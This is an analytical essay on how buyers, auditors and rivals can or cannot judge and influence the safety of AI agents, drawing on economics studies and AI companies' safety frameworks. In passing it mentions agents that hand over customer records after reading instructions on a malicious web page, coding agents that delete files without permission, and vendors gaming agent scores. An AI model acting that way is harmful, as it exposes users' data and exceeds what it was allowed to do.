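Economists distinguish qualities by when, if ever, a buyer can judge them. Diners can read a restaurant's prices before they order, which makes price a search quality. They learn how the food tastes by eating it, so taste is an experience quality. They may never find out whether the kitchen stored the chicken safely, because someone who falls ill two days later can't be sure why. Safe storage is therefore a credence quality, which the buyer has to take on trust.

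Agents have qualities of all these kinds. A business can read about an agent's approval settings before buying it, and will discover its common mistakes within a few weeks. But it may never learn whether the agent would hand over customer records if it read instructions to do so on a malicious web page. A client of the bookkeeping service also can't see whether the employee who approves payments actually reads them.

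Experience is an especially poor guide to rare, severe failures. Suppose the careless service's agent makes a ruinous payment once in 100,000 tasks, and the careful service's agent once in a million. A client with 5,000 tasks a year has a 95% chance of a year without such a payment at the careless service and a 99.5% chance at the careful one. If the client initially thinks its service is equally likely to be careful or careless, its estimate that the service is careless should fall from 50% to only 49% after one clean year, and to 39% after ten.

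Clients could learn much faster by sharing what they know. Among 1,000 such clients, the careless service would make about 50 ruinous payments a year and the careful one about five. But a client usually knows only about its own losses and may not want to publicise them, so somebody has to collect reports from many clients before the difference becomes visible. Such reporting could also change how firms behave, since in the race model described earlier, carelessness stops being an advantage once the chance of discovery is high enough.

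### Restaurant grades

Los Angeles County provides one of the best-known tests of what happens when customers get better information. County inspectors had scored restaurants' hygiene for years, but restaurants didn't have to show customers the results. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. The county responded by giving restaurants grade cards for their windows, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Some cities required restaurants to post the card, while others at first left it optional.

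*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspection results from 1996 to 1998 with tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before restaurants posted hygiene grade cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't change with its hygiene. Once posting became compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. For an average restaurant, the increase from an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year. Hygiene scores also rose by 5.3%.

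Scores also rose by 3.9% where posting was optional. In theory, sellers who can prove their quality will do so without a law. The best restaurants post their grades to stand out, the next best then post theirs to avoid looking like the worst, and eventually customers suspect any restaurant that doesn't post a grade. But Jin and Leslie caution that the restaurants where posting was optional may have expected it to become compulsory.

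It is less clear that the food became safer. Jin and Leslie also found a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness, and used it to argue that kitchens were cleaner and inspectors hadn't just become more lenient. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that more data don't support this result. A severe salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards were introduced, and illness was already falling as the outbreak passed. The original method detected much the same "effect" in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading.

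In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their comparison with California as a whole, but found no significant fall relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but the outbreak explains the same pattern without any such effect.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on revenue and scores, so those results are still good evidence that customers respond to a simple grade. But without the evidence that illness fell, it is hard to know how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% at the start of the programme to 83% by 2003, which could reflect better hygiene, more lenient inspectors or both.

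### Surgeons who avoided sick patients

Grades can do harm when sellers have an easier way to raise them than doing better work. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery for hospitals and surgeons. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. But doctors know things about their patients that the records leave out, so they could still improve their results by turning away people who looked likely to die.

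Suppose a hospital sees 900 fairly healthy patients and 100 very sick ones. Of the healthy patients, 1% die after surgery. Of the very sick, 10% die after surgery and 20% die without it. If the hospital operates on everyone, 19 patients die and it reports a death rate of 1.9%. If it refuses the very sick patients, 29 people die, but its reported rate falls to 1%.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked for this among elderly Americans who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994. The study included patients who never had surgery, because a hospital can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack. It compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

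After the report cards, heart attack patients in the two states became slightly more likely to have bypass surgery, but the whole increase was among healthier patients. Among sicker patients, those who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack, the rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The evidence on deaths was weaker, as sicker patients' death rate rose by about 0.8 points in one version of the analysis and didn't change significantly in the other.

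When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had surgery, as earlier studies had done, the report cards seemed to have saved lives. They also cite a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said the cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

The cards did some good. Sicker heart attack patients became more likely to get treatment at teaching hospitals, which may have suited them better. Surgeons may also have improved their work over a longer period than the study covered. In the short run, however, Dranove and colleagues conclude that the harm outweighed the benefit. Leslie, who co-wrote the restaurant study, expected similar trouble if someone graded health insurers. He told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade, even if the criteria weren't the right ones.

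A company could improve its agent's record in the same way. If buyers compared refund agents by how often customers overturned the agents' decisions, a vendor could have its agent pass every difficult case to the shop's own staff. The agent's score would improve without its decisions getting any better. The shop might even be safer, but buyers couldn't use the score to judge how the agent handles a hard case.

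### Who chooses the inspector?

Outside auditors have their own incentives, so an audit may not solve the problem. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories have to submit an environmental audit every year. The factories chose and paid their own auditors, often for less than it cost to take the measurements.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state regulator at 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

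Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, an air pollutant. Independent inspectors measured the same pollutant at the same factories and found 59% over the limit. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the inspectors' readings. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a pollution standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one.

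The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts. Honest reports probably mattered because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or power of about one factory in ten. Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show whether the random assignment, the central fund, the repeat checks or the pay for accuracy made the most difference.

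A company that hires someone to audit its agents, as several AI companies have agreed to do under the White House Accord, may face the same conflict of interest as the factories. The repeat checks could work for agents too. An inspector could send a shop fake refund requests, some fraudulent, and count how many it pays. The shop would find this hard to game as long as it didn't choose the inspector and couldn't tell which requests were fake. The test would also measure what human approval achieves, whereas a shop can truthfully advertise that a person approves every refund even if that person never reads the requests.

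### When customers want leniency

Buyers who can tell a strict seller from a lax one may still choose the lax one. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more of their customers' cars, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The study isn't an experiment, so areas with more facilities may differ in other ways, such as having newer cars. But the lost customers fit the researchers' explanation that drivers punish strict testers by going elsewhere.

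The drivers had little reason to want an honest test. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs, while everyone nearby breathes the exhaust. Diners in Los Angeles wanted clean kitchens because dirty ones would make them sick. Better information therefore encourages safety only if poor safety hurts the buyer, or if someone else with power over the seller, such as Gujarat's regulator, uses the information.

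A business that lets an agent pay its bills is more like the diners. It loses its own money if the agent makes a mistake, so it wants to know how reliable the agent is. An employer whose agent screens job applications is more like the drivers, because the good candidates the agent rejects are harmed most. Showing the employer a measure of wrongful rejections might change nothing unless candidates or a court could see it too.

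Programmers bear only part of the harm when an AI agent makes a mistake. If it deletes their files, they suffer, but if it exposes their customers' data, much of the harm falls on the customers. An AI developer that required frequent approvals could lose users for the same reason that a strict emissions tester loses drivers, although the users might be right that the approvals achieve little.

### What buyers can find out about agents

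*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of public information about agents. It covers 30 prominent general-purpose agents available at the end of 2025, including chat assistants, browser agents and platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each one, such as its price, the model it runs on and how a user can stop it.

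Eight of these fields concerned safety. Across the 30 agents, the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, or 56%. The developers of 25 agents published no results from their own safety tests, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents. Only four agents (ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. The others had at most an evaluation of the underlying model, which can miss dangers that arise once a developer gives that model tools, memory and permission to act.

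Buyers can much more easily find out what controls an agent has. Staufer and colleagues found, for example, that ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before a purchase, while Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not ask for approval after starting a task. They found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Buyers can therefore often compare how much autonomy two products allow, but not how much harm results from it.

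These gaps don't show that the agents are unsafe. The researchers used only public documents and didn't test the products, so a developer may have run good tests and shown the results only to large customers. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies offered substantial comments. Developers have also released many new agents since the end of 2025, and some may have published more information.

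Reports of accidents and security flaws do not yet help buyers much. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or security concerns for eight of the agents, including Claude Code, the only agent with public information in all eight safety fields. Popular agents attract more attention from security researchers, and open developers may report more of their own problems. A buyer who avoided every agent with a known incident could choose one that nobody had examined.

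Safety information was scarcest for the business platforms, where 66% of the safety fields were empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Many of these platforms have data security certificates, which large buyers often require. But a certificate that a company stores data properly is little help in predicting what its agent will do with a refund request. HubSpot, which sells software for marketing and customer service, reported that an outside firm had tested the security of its agents, but gave no details of the methods or results.

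Responsibility on these platforms is also divided. HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will use an agent for, and the customers can't inspect the model inside it. HubSpot requires approval for a new agent's actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. Even if HubSpot's documentation were perfect, a shopper couldn't learn from it which settings a particular shop had chosen.

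Shoppers often can't tell that an agent is involved. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented policy of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI, and business platforms generally leave disclosure to the deployer. A customer who gets a strange refusal may blame a careless employee when the cause is an unsupervised agent. The shop's reputation might suffer either way, but the customer wouldn't learn to avoid other shops with unsupervised agents.

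An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* by Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), covered 67 agents available at the end of 2024. Only 19% had a public safety policy, compared with half of the agents in the later edition. The difference may partly reflect which agents were included, because the later edition covered widely used products, mostly from large companies, while more than a quarter of the earlier agents were academic projects. The share with public information about outside safety testing was about 9% in the earlier edition and 10% in the later one.

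### What large companies disclose

Customers and investors could also learn about deployments from what companies say about their own use of AI. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined annual reports and other public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. The study recorded whether each company acknowledged any of 24 risks from AI. A language model classified the passages, and people checked the results.

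Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest did the same. Companies that did acknowledge risks rarely mentioned those most closely connected to autonomy.

| Risk | Acknowledged by the 100 largest | Acknowledged by the 1,000 largest (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 16.1% |
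| AI that performs unreliably | 18% | 3.6% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% |
| Loss of human agency, including handing key decisions to AI | 4% | 0.4% |
| AI that acts against its users' or designers' goals | 2% | 0.2% |

The low figures don't prove that companies ignore these risks. Many large companies may still use agents too little to have much to report, and a company may manage a risk well without writing about it. Acknowledging a risk also doesn't make a company careful, since a lawyer can add a sentence about unreliable AI to an annual report without the company changing how it uses AI.

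A buyer would learn more from a description of what companies do about each risk. Saeri and colleagues tried to collect such descriptions and found that 71 of the 100 largest companies mentioned at least one safeguard. But the companies rarely gave enough detail to show which risk a safeguard addressed, so the researchers dropped that part of the analysis.

Saeri and colleagues say current rules do little to fill the gap. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to give some notices to individuals and technical documents to regulators, but not to report publicly on the AI risks they face or create. The Hiroshima AI Process framework, an international reporting scheme, is voluntary, and nobody verifies what companies submit.

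Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard list of risks and what they are doing about each one. They point out that when Britain required listed companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European firms. This precedent is hopeful, but emissions are easier to compare because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same at every company. Two companies that both report "human oversight" of their agents may mean very different things. A reporting rule would be more useful if it asked for something outsiders could check, such as how many planted errors a company's reviewers caught.

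## Do organisations copy each other's use of AI agents?

Firms seem to follow each other's plans to invest in AI, and engineers are more likely to try an agent when their colleagues use one. But nobody has yet shown that organisations copy how loosely others supervise their agents. A firm can match its rivals' spending on AI and still have a person approve every payment. Companies also publish so little about how they supervise agents that managers elsewhere may not know enough to copy them.

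### Rules, imitation and training

Institutional isomorphism is the sociological term for the tendency of organisations in a field to grow alike. It comes from *The Iron Cage Revisited* by DiMaggio and Powell (1983, reprinted 2000). According to *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, from Stanford GSB, Powell had noticed colourfully dressed students changing into muted business clothes just before job interviews. DiMaggio and Powell set out to explain this kind of sameness and described three routes to it.

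Coercive pressure comes from laws and from organisations that others depend on. If a bank requires the firms that process its invoices to have a person approve any large payment an agent makes, all of them will add that step. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. A hospital that doesn't know whether an agent should book appointments unsupervised may do whatever a respected hospital nearby does. Normative pressure comes from shared professional training. Accountants learn that whoever enters a payment shouldn't also approve it, so accountants at unconnected firms may all refuse to let one agent do both.

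Most of these examples favour caution, but each could instead lead to more autonomy for agents. The bank could demand such fast processing that nobody has time to approve payments. The respected hospital could let its agent book everything. Programmers who learned to code with auto-approve switched on may expect the same setting at work.

DiMaggio and Powell argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main force making organisations more bureaucratic. *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2025) applies their theory to government agencies and suggests that imitation and compliance help explain why some barriers to AI persist, so an agency may hold back partly because other agencies do.

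Rules that restrain AI agents may spread between organisations more easily than the careful checking those rules are meant to ensure. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a paper about how AI changes office writing, predicts that organisations in high-stakes fields will adopt similar approval chains, sign-off rules and audits because these make an organisation look competent, but that they will differ much more in how people check the work. For example, two law firms could both require a lawyer to sign every document an AI drafts, but only one firm's lawyers might read the documents before signing. The prediction is theoretical, but it fits the earlier evidence that people often approve agents' actions without close review.

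### Telling firms what their rivals do

The best evidence that firms respond to each other's use of AI comes from *Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added an experiment to a regular business survey run by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. In late 2025, senior executives at 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries guessed what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. The researchers then told a random half of them the shares estimated from an earlier round of the survey. All the executives then predicted how many similar firms would invest in AI over the next year, and how much of their own firm's investment would go to AI.

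| Average prediction for the next year | Firms not told | Firms told |
|---|---|---|
| Similar firms at home that will invest in AI | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Similar firms in Germany, France and Italy that will invest in AI | 28.2% | 31.5% |
| Share of the firm's own investment that will go to AI | 8.3% | 10.1% |

The firms that received information learned about domestic and foreign firms at the same time, so the researchers had to separate the two effects. They could do this because executives had made different mistakes. An executive who had guessed the foreign figure correctly but the domestic figure badly learned something new only about domestic firms. Baumann and colleagues estimate that a one-percentage-point increase in the share of domestic peers a firm expects to invest raises its own planned AI share by 0.57 points. The estimate for foreign peers is −0.22 points, statistically indistinguishable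 from zero.

These estimates roughly reproduce the overall result. The information raised expectations about domestic peers by 4.3 points, which implies an increase of about 2.5 points in a firm's own AI share. It raised expectations about foreign peers by 3.3 points, which implies a fall of about 0.7 points. The net increase is therefore about 1.7 points, close to the 1.8 in the table.

Economists call this a strategic complementarity, meaning that one firm's adoption raises the incentive of others to adopt. It can also hold firms back. Executives had underestimated domestic investment by 14 points on average, so learning the correct figure usually raised their plans, but it tended to lower the plans of firms that had overestimated investment. Accurate figures might likewise make managers more cautious if they wrongly believed that all their rivals had stopped approving agents' actions.

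The experiment measured plans rather than actual spending, so some executives may have given a higher figure because they had just heard that other firms were investing and thought they should too. That would not easily explain why only the domestic figures mattered, but it could have inflated the effect.

### Why Italian firms responded differently

Three of the same researchers had already run a similar experiment in Italy and found no clear effect on plans to use AI. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) used a Bank of Italy survey of about 3,080 firms in early 2025. Among firms that learned how many similar companies used advanced technologies, the share planning to use robots by 2027 rose from 37.6% to 44.3%. Plans to use predictive AI, which makes forecasts and classifications, rose by 2.1 percentage points, and plans to use generative AI, which produces text or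 images, fell by 0.2 points. Neither change in AI plans was statistically significant.

These results are too imprecise to show that Italian firms ignored their rivals' use of AI. The 90% confidence intervals include increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 points for generative AI. The effect on predictive AI could therefore have been as large as the effect on robots.

The two experiments also gave firms different information. The Italian firms received one figure for the share of similar firms using AI, robots or both, while the firms in the later experiment received figures for AI alone. A factory owner who hears that 60% of similar factories use "robotics and/or AI" may reasonably think mostly of robots.

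The experiments also measured different outcomes. In the Italian experiment, Cullen and colleagues asked whether a firm would use AI at all, and about half of the firms that received no information already planned to use each kind. If a firm raised AI from 5% to 8% of its investment, that would count as a change in the European experiment but not in the Italian one. When Baumann and colleagues looked only at whether the European firms planned to invest anything in AI, they also found no significant effect. The results may therefore conflict much less than they first appear to.

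Timing may also have mattered. Cullen and colleagues suggest that firms felt less pressure to match rivals' AI than to match their robots because many rivals were still experimenting with AI, whereas companies had used robots extensively for years. By the end of 2025, AI may have seemed more established. They also describe an experiment by Menkhoff (2025) in which German firms became more likely to adopt AI after learning about its productivity gains and their industry's adoption rate. Because the firms received both pieces of information, imitation may not explain the result.

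It is also unclear why firms follow their peers. They may fear falling behind or take their rivals' investment as a sign that AI works. Baumann and colleagues found a stronger response in less concentrated markets, where firms usually face more competition (0.80 points, compared with 0.42 in more concentrated markets). In Italy, the response for robots was somewhat larger in more concentrated markets. Both comparisons are statistically weak.

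A shop's reason for copying its rivals matters for supervision. If it drops approvals because it thinks rivals have found this safe, it may restore them after a rival has an expensive accident, but it may not if it dropped them to match a rival's prices.

Neither experiment measured how closely firms supervise AI. A firm that raises its AI budget could spend the money on agents that act alone, on software that forecasts demand, or on better monitoring of the agents it already has.

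### Peer influence inside Microsoft

Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied which Microsoft engineers tried GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, in early 2026 and which ones kept using it. They also measured how much code adopters produced. They left out engineers who had access to Claude Code, because they already had a similar agent.

The strongest predictor of first use was whether an engineer's skip-level peers, the people who report to the same manager's manager, used the tool. If more than a quarter of them had used it in the past two weeks, the engineer's odds of trying it that week were 216% higher than if no coworkers had used it. In terms of probability rather than odds, a 2% chance of trying the tool in a given week would rise to about 6%.

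Colleagues' use of the tool was less strongly linked to continued use than to first use. Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted engineers as continuing if they used the tool on at least five of the first 14 days. Having many skip-level peers who used it raised the odds of continuing by 66%. A manager's use raised the odds of trying the tool by 82% but the odds of continuing by only 22%. Colleagues may therefore be better at getting people to try an agent than at making it useful to them.

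The study can't show that colleagues caused any of this. Engineers with similar interests often work together, and teammates may all try an agent in the same month because they have started a project well suited to agents. The researchers adjusted for the week, the division and each engineer's earlier activity, but not for everything that teammates share. A manager's use may also signal that the manager expects everyone to use the tool, which would be closer to coercion than imitation.

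Even if the influence is real, it operates among people who work for the same employer and review each other's code, and competing firms have no such contact. The study recorded whether engineers used the agent, but not what they allowed it to do. An engineer might learn from a colleague how to switch off permission prompts, or which commands should never run without approval, and both would look the same in these data.

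### Copying what rivals announce

Managers usually see other companies' announcements rather than their AI settings. *Caught up in the AI rat race* finds that pressure from rivals' technology leads public companies to overstate their investment in AI, a practice known as AI washing. The study ranks each company among its peers in tenths, first by reported AI investment and then by actual AI investment. A company in the top tenth for reported investment but in the middle for actual investment would count as overstating.

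Companies might also exaggerate their AI investment because of pressures other than competition, such as a fall in sales. The study therefore uses AI breakthroughs and state tax credits for research, which can increase pressure from rivals without any action by the company. It finds that this pressure increased overstatement, except where companies had strong reasons to keep their plans from competitors. Companies that overstated their AI investment attracted more capital but operated less efficiently than companies that reported it accurately.

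Exaggerated claims about agents' autonomy could loosen a norm even if no organisation had yet loosened its practice. Suppose a retailer announces that agents now "handle" all its refunds, although an employee still approves the large ones. If a rival believes the announcement and stops having employees approve its own large refunds, it has copied something the retailer never did. Likewise, a company that advertises human oversight it doesn't practise might lead a more honest rival to actually introduce it.

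Little evidence so far suggests that boasts have misled most firms about AI in general. Convincing boasts should have made the European executives overestimate how many of their peers had invested, but they underestimated it. However, more than half of the firms in that survey had fewer than 15 workers, and their rivals probably make few public statements about AI. The survey also did not ask what executives believed about how other firms supervise agents.

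### Are permission settings and guidelines spreading?

Programmers leave better evidence because many publish their projects on GitHub. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that some configuration files list the actions an agent may take without approval. Researchers could use these files to compare projects that give agents a lot of autonomy with projects that supervise them closely. They could also follow the files over time to see whether a project loosens its settings after similar projects do.

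So far, organisations have few public permission settings to copy. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files on GitHub and identified only 31 that declared permissions. The search may have missed some, because different agents write permissions in different ways. Many Claude Code users have rules that skip permission prompts, but most of these rules are probably in private files.

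Madatha, who works for an IT services company and proposes a tool for managing these files, also reports that 10.1% of the configuration files in a wider sample were exact copies of files in other projects. But the files in that sample were mostly ordinary ones for automating software building and testing, so the figure can't show how often people copy rules for agents.

More is known about written guidelines. Many projects include a text file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that tells an agent how to work on the code, for example by running the tests before it reports that a task is finished. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular projects and found such files in 26.3% of them. The table shows how often the text of these files had signs of a common origin. The categories overlap.

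| Sign of a common origin | Share of projects with guidelines |
|---|---|
| Text typical of a coding agent's command for drafting the file | 15.8% |
| A block that other software inserted | 1.6% |
| A paragraph identical to one in files from at least two other owners | 3.4% |
| An identical paragraph, with no sign of a drafting command or inserted block | 1.7% |
| A whole file nearly identical to another owner's | 1.0% |

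Word-for-word copying between projects therefore looks rare, and shared software accounts for more of the similarity. *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on how AI shapes language and institutions, suggests that organisations that rely on the same few models may start out with similar text before they imitate anyone. Shared product defaults can also make organisations alike without imitation.

Zarzycki's method would miss people who borrow an idea and put it in their own words. But the projects also disagree on fairly basic matters, which suggests that they don't yet share a norm. Among files with rules on commit messages, the short notes that describe each saved change, 7.4% forbid crediting AI in them and 3.5% require it. Among files with rules on pull request descriptions, 5.7% require disclosing AI use and 1.9% forbid it.

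Projects have converged much more on the name of the guidelines file than on its content. Between January and August 2025, 73.7% of projects adding guidelines for the first time started with CLAUDE.md, the name Anthropic's agent looks for. Since May 2026 only 17.1% have, and most now start with AGENTS.md, an open format. This fits the prediction that organisations will copy the form of a control more readily than its content, although developers may simply want one file that several agents can read.

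Copying guidelines more often wouldn't necessarily make projects safer. *From Individual to Social Imitation* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) simulated organisations that could copy either a successful neighbour or practices a wider community had drawn from many successful organisations. The community's practices worked no better than the neighbour's unless the organisation first checked whether they suited it. The model doesn't represent AI companies, but a similar problem could arise with AI agents. A small shop might copy a bank's rule that agents can make payments under $500 without approval, but not the fraud monitoring that makes the rule safe at the bank.

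Written guidelines are also weaker than permission settings, because an agent may not follow an instruction, while a setting can block the action. Researchers could test whether firms copy the settings themselves by adapting the European experiment. They could tell a randomly chosen half of a group of shops how many similar shops let agents pay refunds without approval, then compare the two halves' settings six months later.

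## Have careful AI companies pulled their rivals up?

Careful AI companies have probably led their rivals to adopt easy safety measures, such as publishing a safety plan. They have had much less success with harder ones, such as delaying a new model. In February 2026, Anthropic itself dropped a pledge to hold back dangerous models, partly because its rivals might not hold back theirs. By November, both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for limits that would apply to every leading developer.

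### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains how a race to the top should work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A careful company publishes its safety techniques, and other companies adopt them. Its good practices attract talented staff, so rivals copy the practices to compete for the same people. It also publishes detailed analyses of risk, which help the public oversee the whole industry.

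Amodei gives the most detail about recruitment. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This could work even where customers can't judge safety, because AI researchers are far better at telling a serious safety programme from a token one. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. If adopting it would delay a rival by months, the rival might offer recruits higher pay instead.

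He also admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a careful company that catches up with a careless leader shrinks the leader's advantage, which gives the leader more reason to cut safety. The careful company's example would have to do enough good to outweigh this.

### How safety frameworks spread

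The best test of the argument is the spread of safety frameworks, in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It listed dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each would require. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that followed Anthropic and report that many modelled theirs on its policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises Anthropic's later changes but still credits the company with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their frameworks.

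Governments may deserve much of the credit for the frameworks that later companies published. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including Meta, promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework about a week before that summit, and the deadline explains its timing much better than competition with Anthropic does. The promise can't explain OpenAI's framework, which came out five months before the Seoul summit. Google DeepMind published its own only days before Seoul, so either the summit or competition could explain its timing.

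Companies may also have heard the idea from the same people. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea of such policies. If several companies heard that pitch, some might have written frameworks even without Anthropic's example.

California and New York have since passed laws that require large developers to publish frameworks. Williams and Freund write that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for these laws and for European rules. Karnofsky had hoped for this from the start, because a legislature can more easily require what companies already do. The early frameworks may therefore have had their greatest effect through legislation, which also covers companies that would never have followed Anthropic's example.

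Similar frameworks don't necessarily offer similar protection, because they differ in how detailed they are and how closely companies follow them. Rivals sometimes press each other to improve. For example, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised the tests that Anthropic used to rule out dangerous abilities in AI research.

The promises in a published framework can also lead a company to build working safeguards. Karnofsky believes that without something very like its policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The work focused on chemical and biological weapons and needed help from many departments with other priorities. This is an insider's judgement, and Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

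These frameworks deal with catastrophes, so they have little to do with whether a shop's agent may issue a refund without asking. A developer can have an excellent plan to guard against biological weapons and still ship a coding agent that deletes files without permission.

### What Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The company removed that language when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

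The pledge had always had exceptions. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had reached, or would soon reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause to its own framework in April 2025. So companies can adopt similar exceptions as well as similar safeguards, although OpenAI may have reached the idea independently.

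The 2026 rewrite went further. Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals didn't match them. It now promises weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing safeguards, but it turned some promises, such as protecting its models from theft by the most capable governments, into recommendations for the whole industry.

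Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A table in an appendix lists what Anthropic will do in response to its competitors. Its first two rows apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

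| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall level of safety | Yes |
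| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic makes no promise in the appendix covering a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the greatest temptation to cut safety. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it leaves that decision to itself.

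In the last row, Anthropic promises to take part in a race to the top, but only for safeguards it could adopt with no more expense or effort than its competitor. Williams and Freund welcome the promise and want other companies to copy it. They also worry that some companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

Competition was only one reason for the change. Karnofsky had pushed for it for about a year, mainly to correct what he saw as design flaws. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the next danger levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models against state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same. He also thought the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk, because admitting that a model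 had reached a danger level would have had such serious consequences.

The timing supports part of this account. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached a danger level for automating AI research. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed that level, along with a promise to show how Anthropic had dealt with the risks beyond it. Anthropic had made a similar change in May 2025, when it narrowed a security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders in the same month that it began applying the standard. It said that the dangers didn't warrant protection against insiders. That may be right, but a company that can rewrite its own rules will be tempted to do so when they start to constrain it.

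Karnofsky doesn't regard the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, which contrasts oddly with the policy he helped write. But he says slowing down might be a good idea if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same. So competition mattered even in his account, because it made keeping the old promise look like a sacrifice that would achieve nothing.

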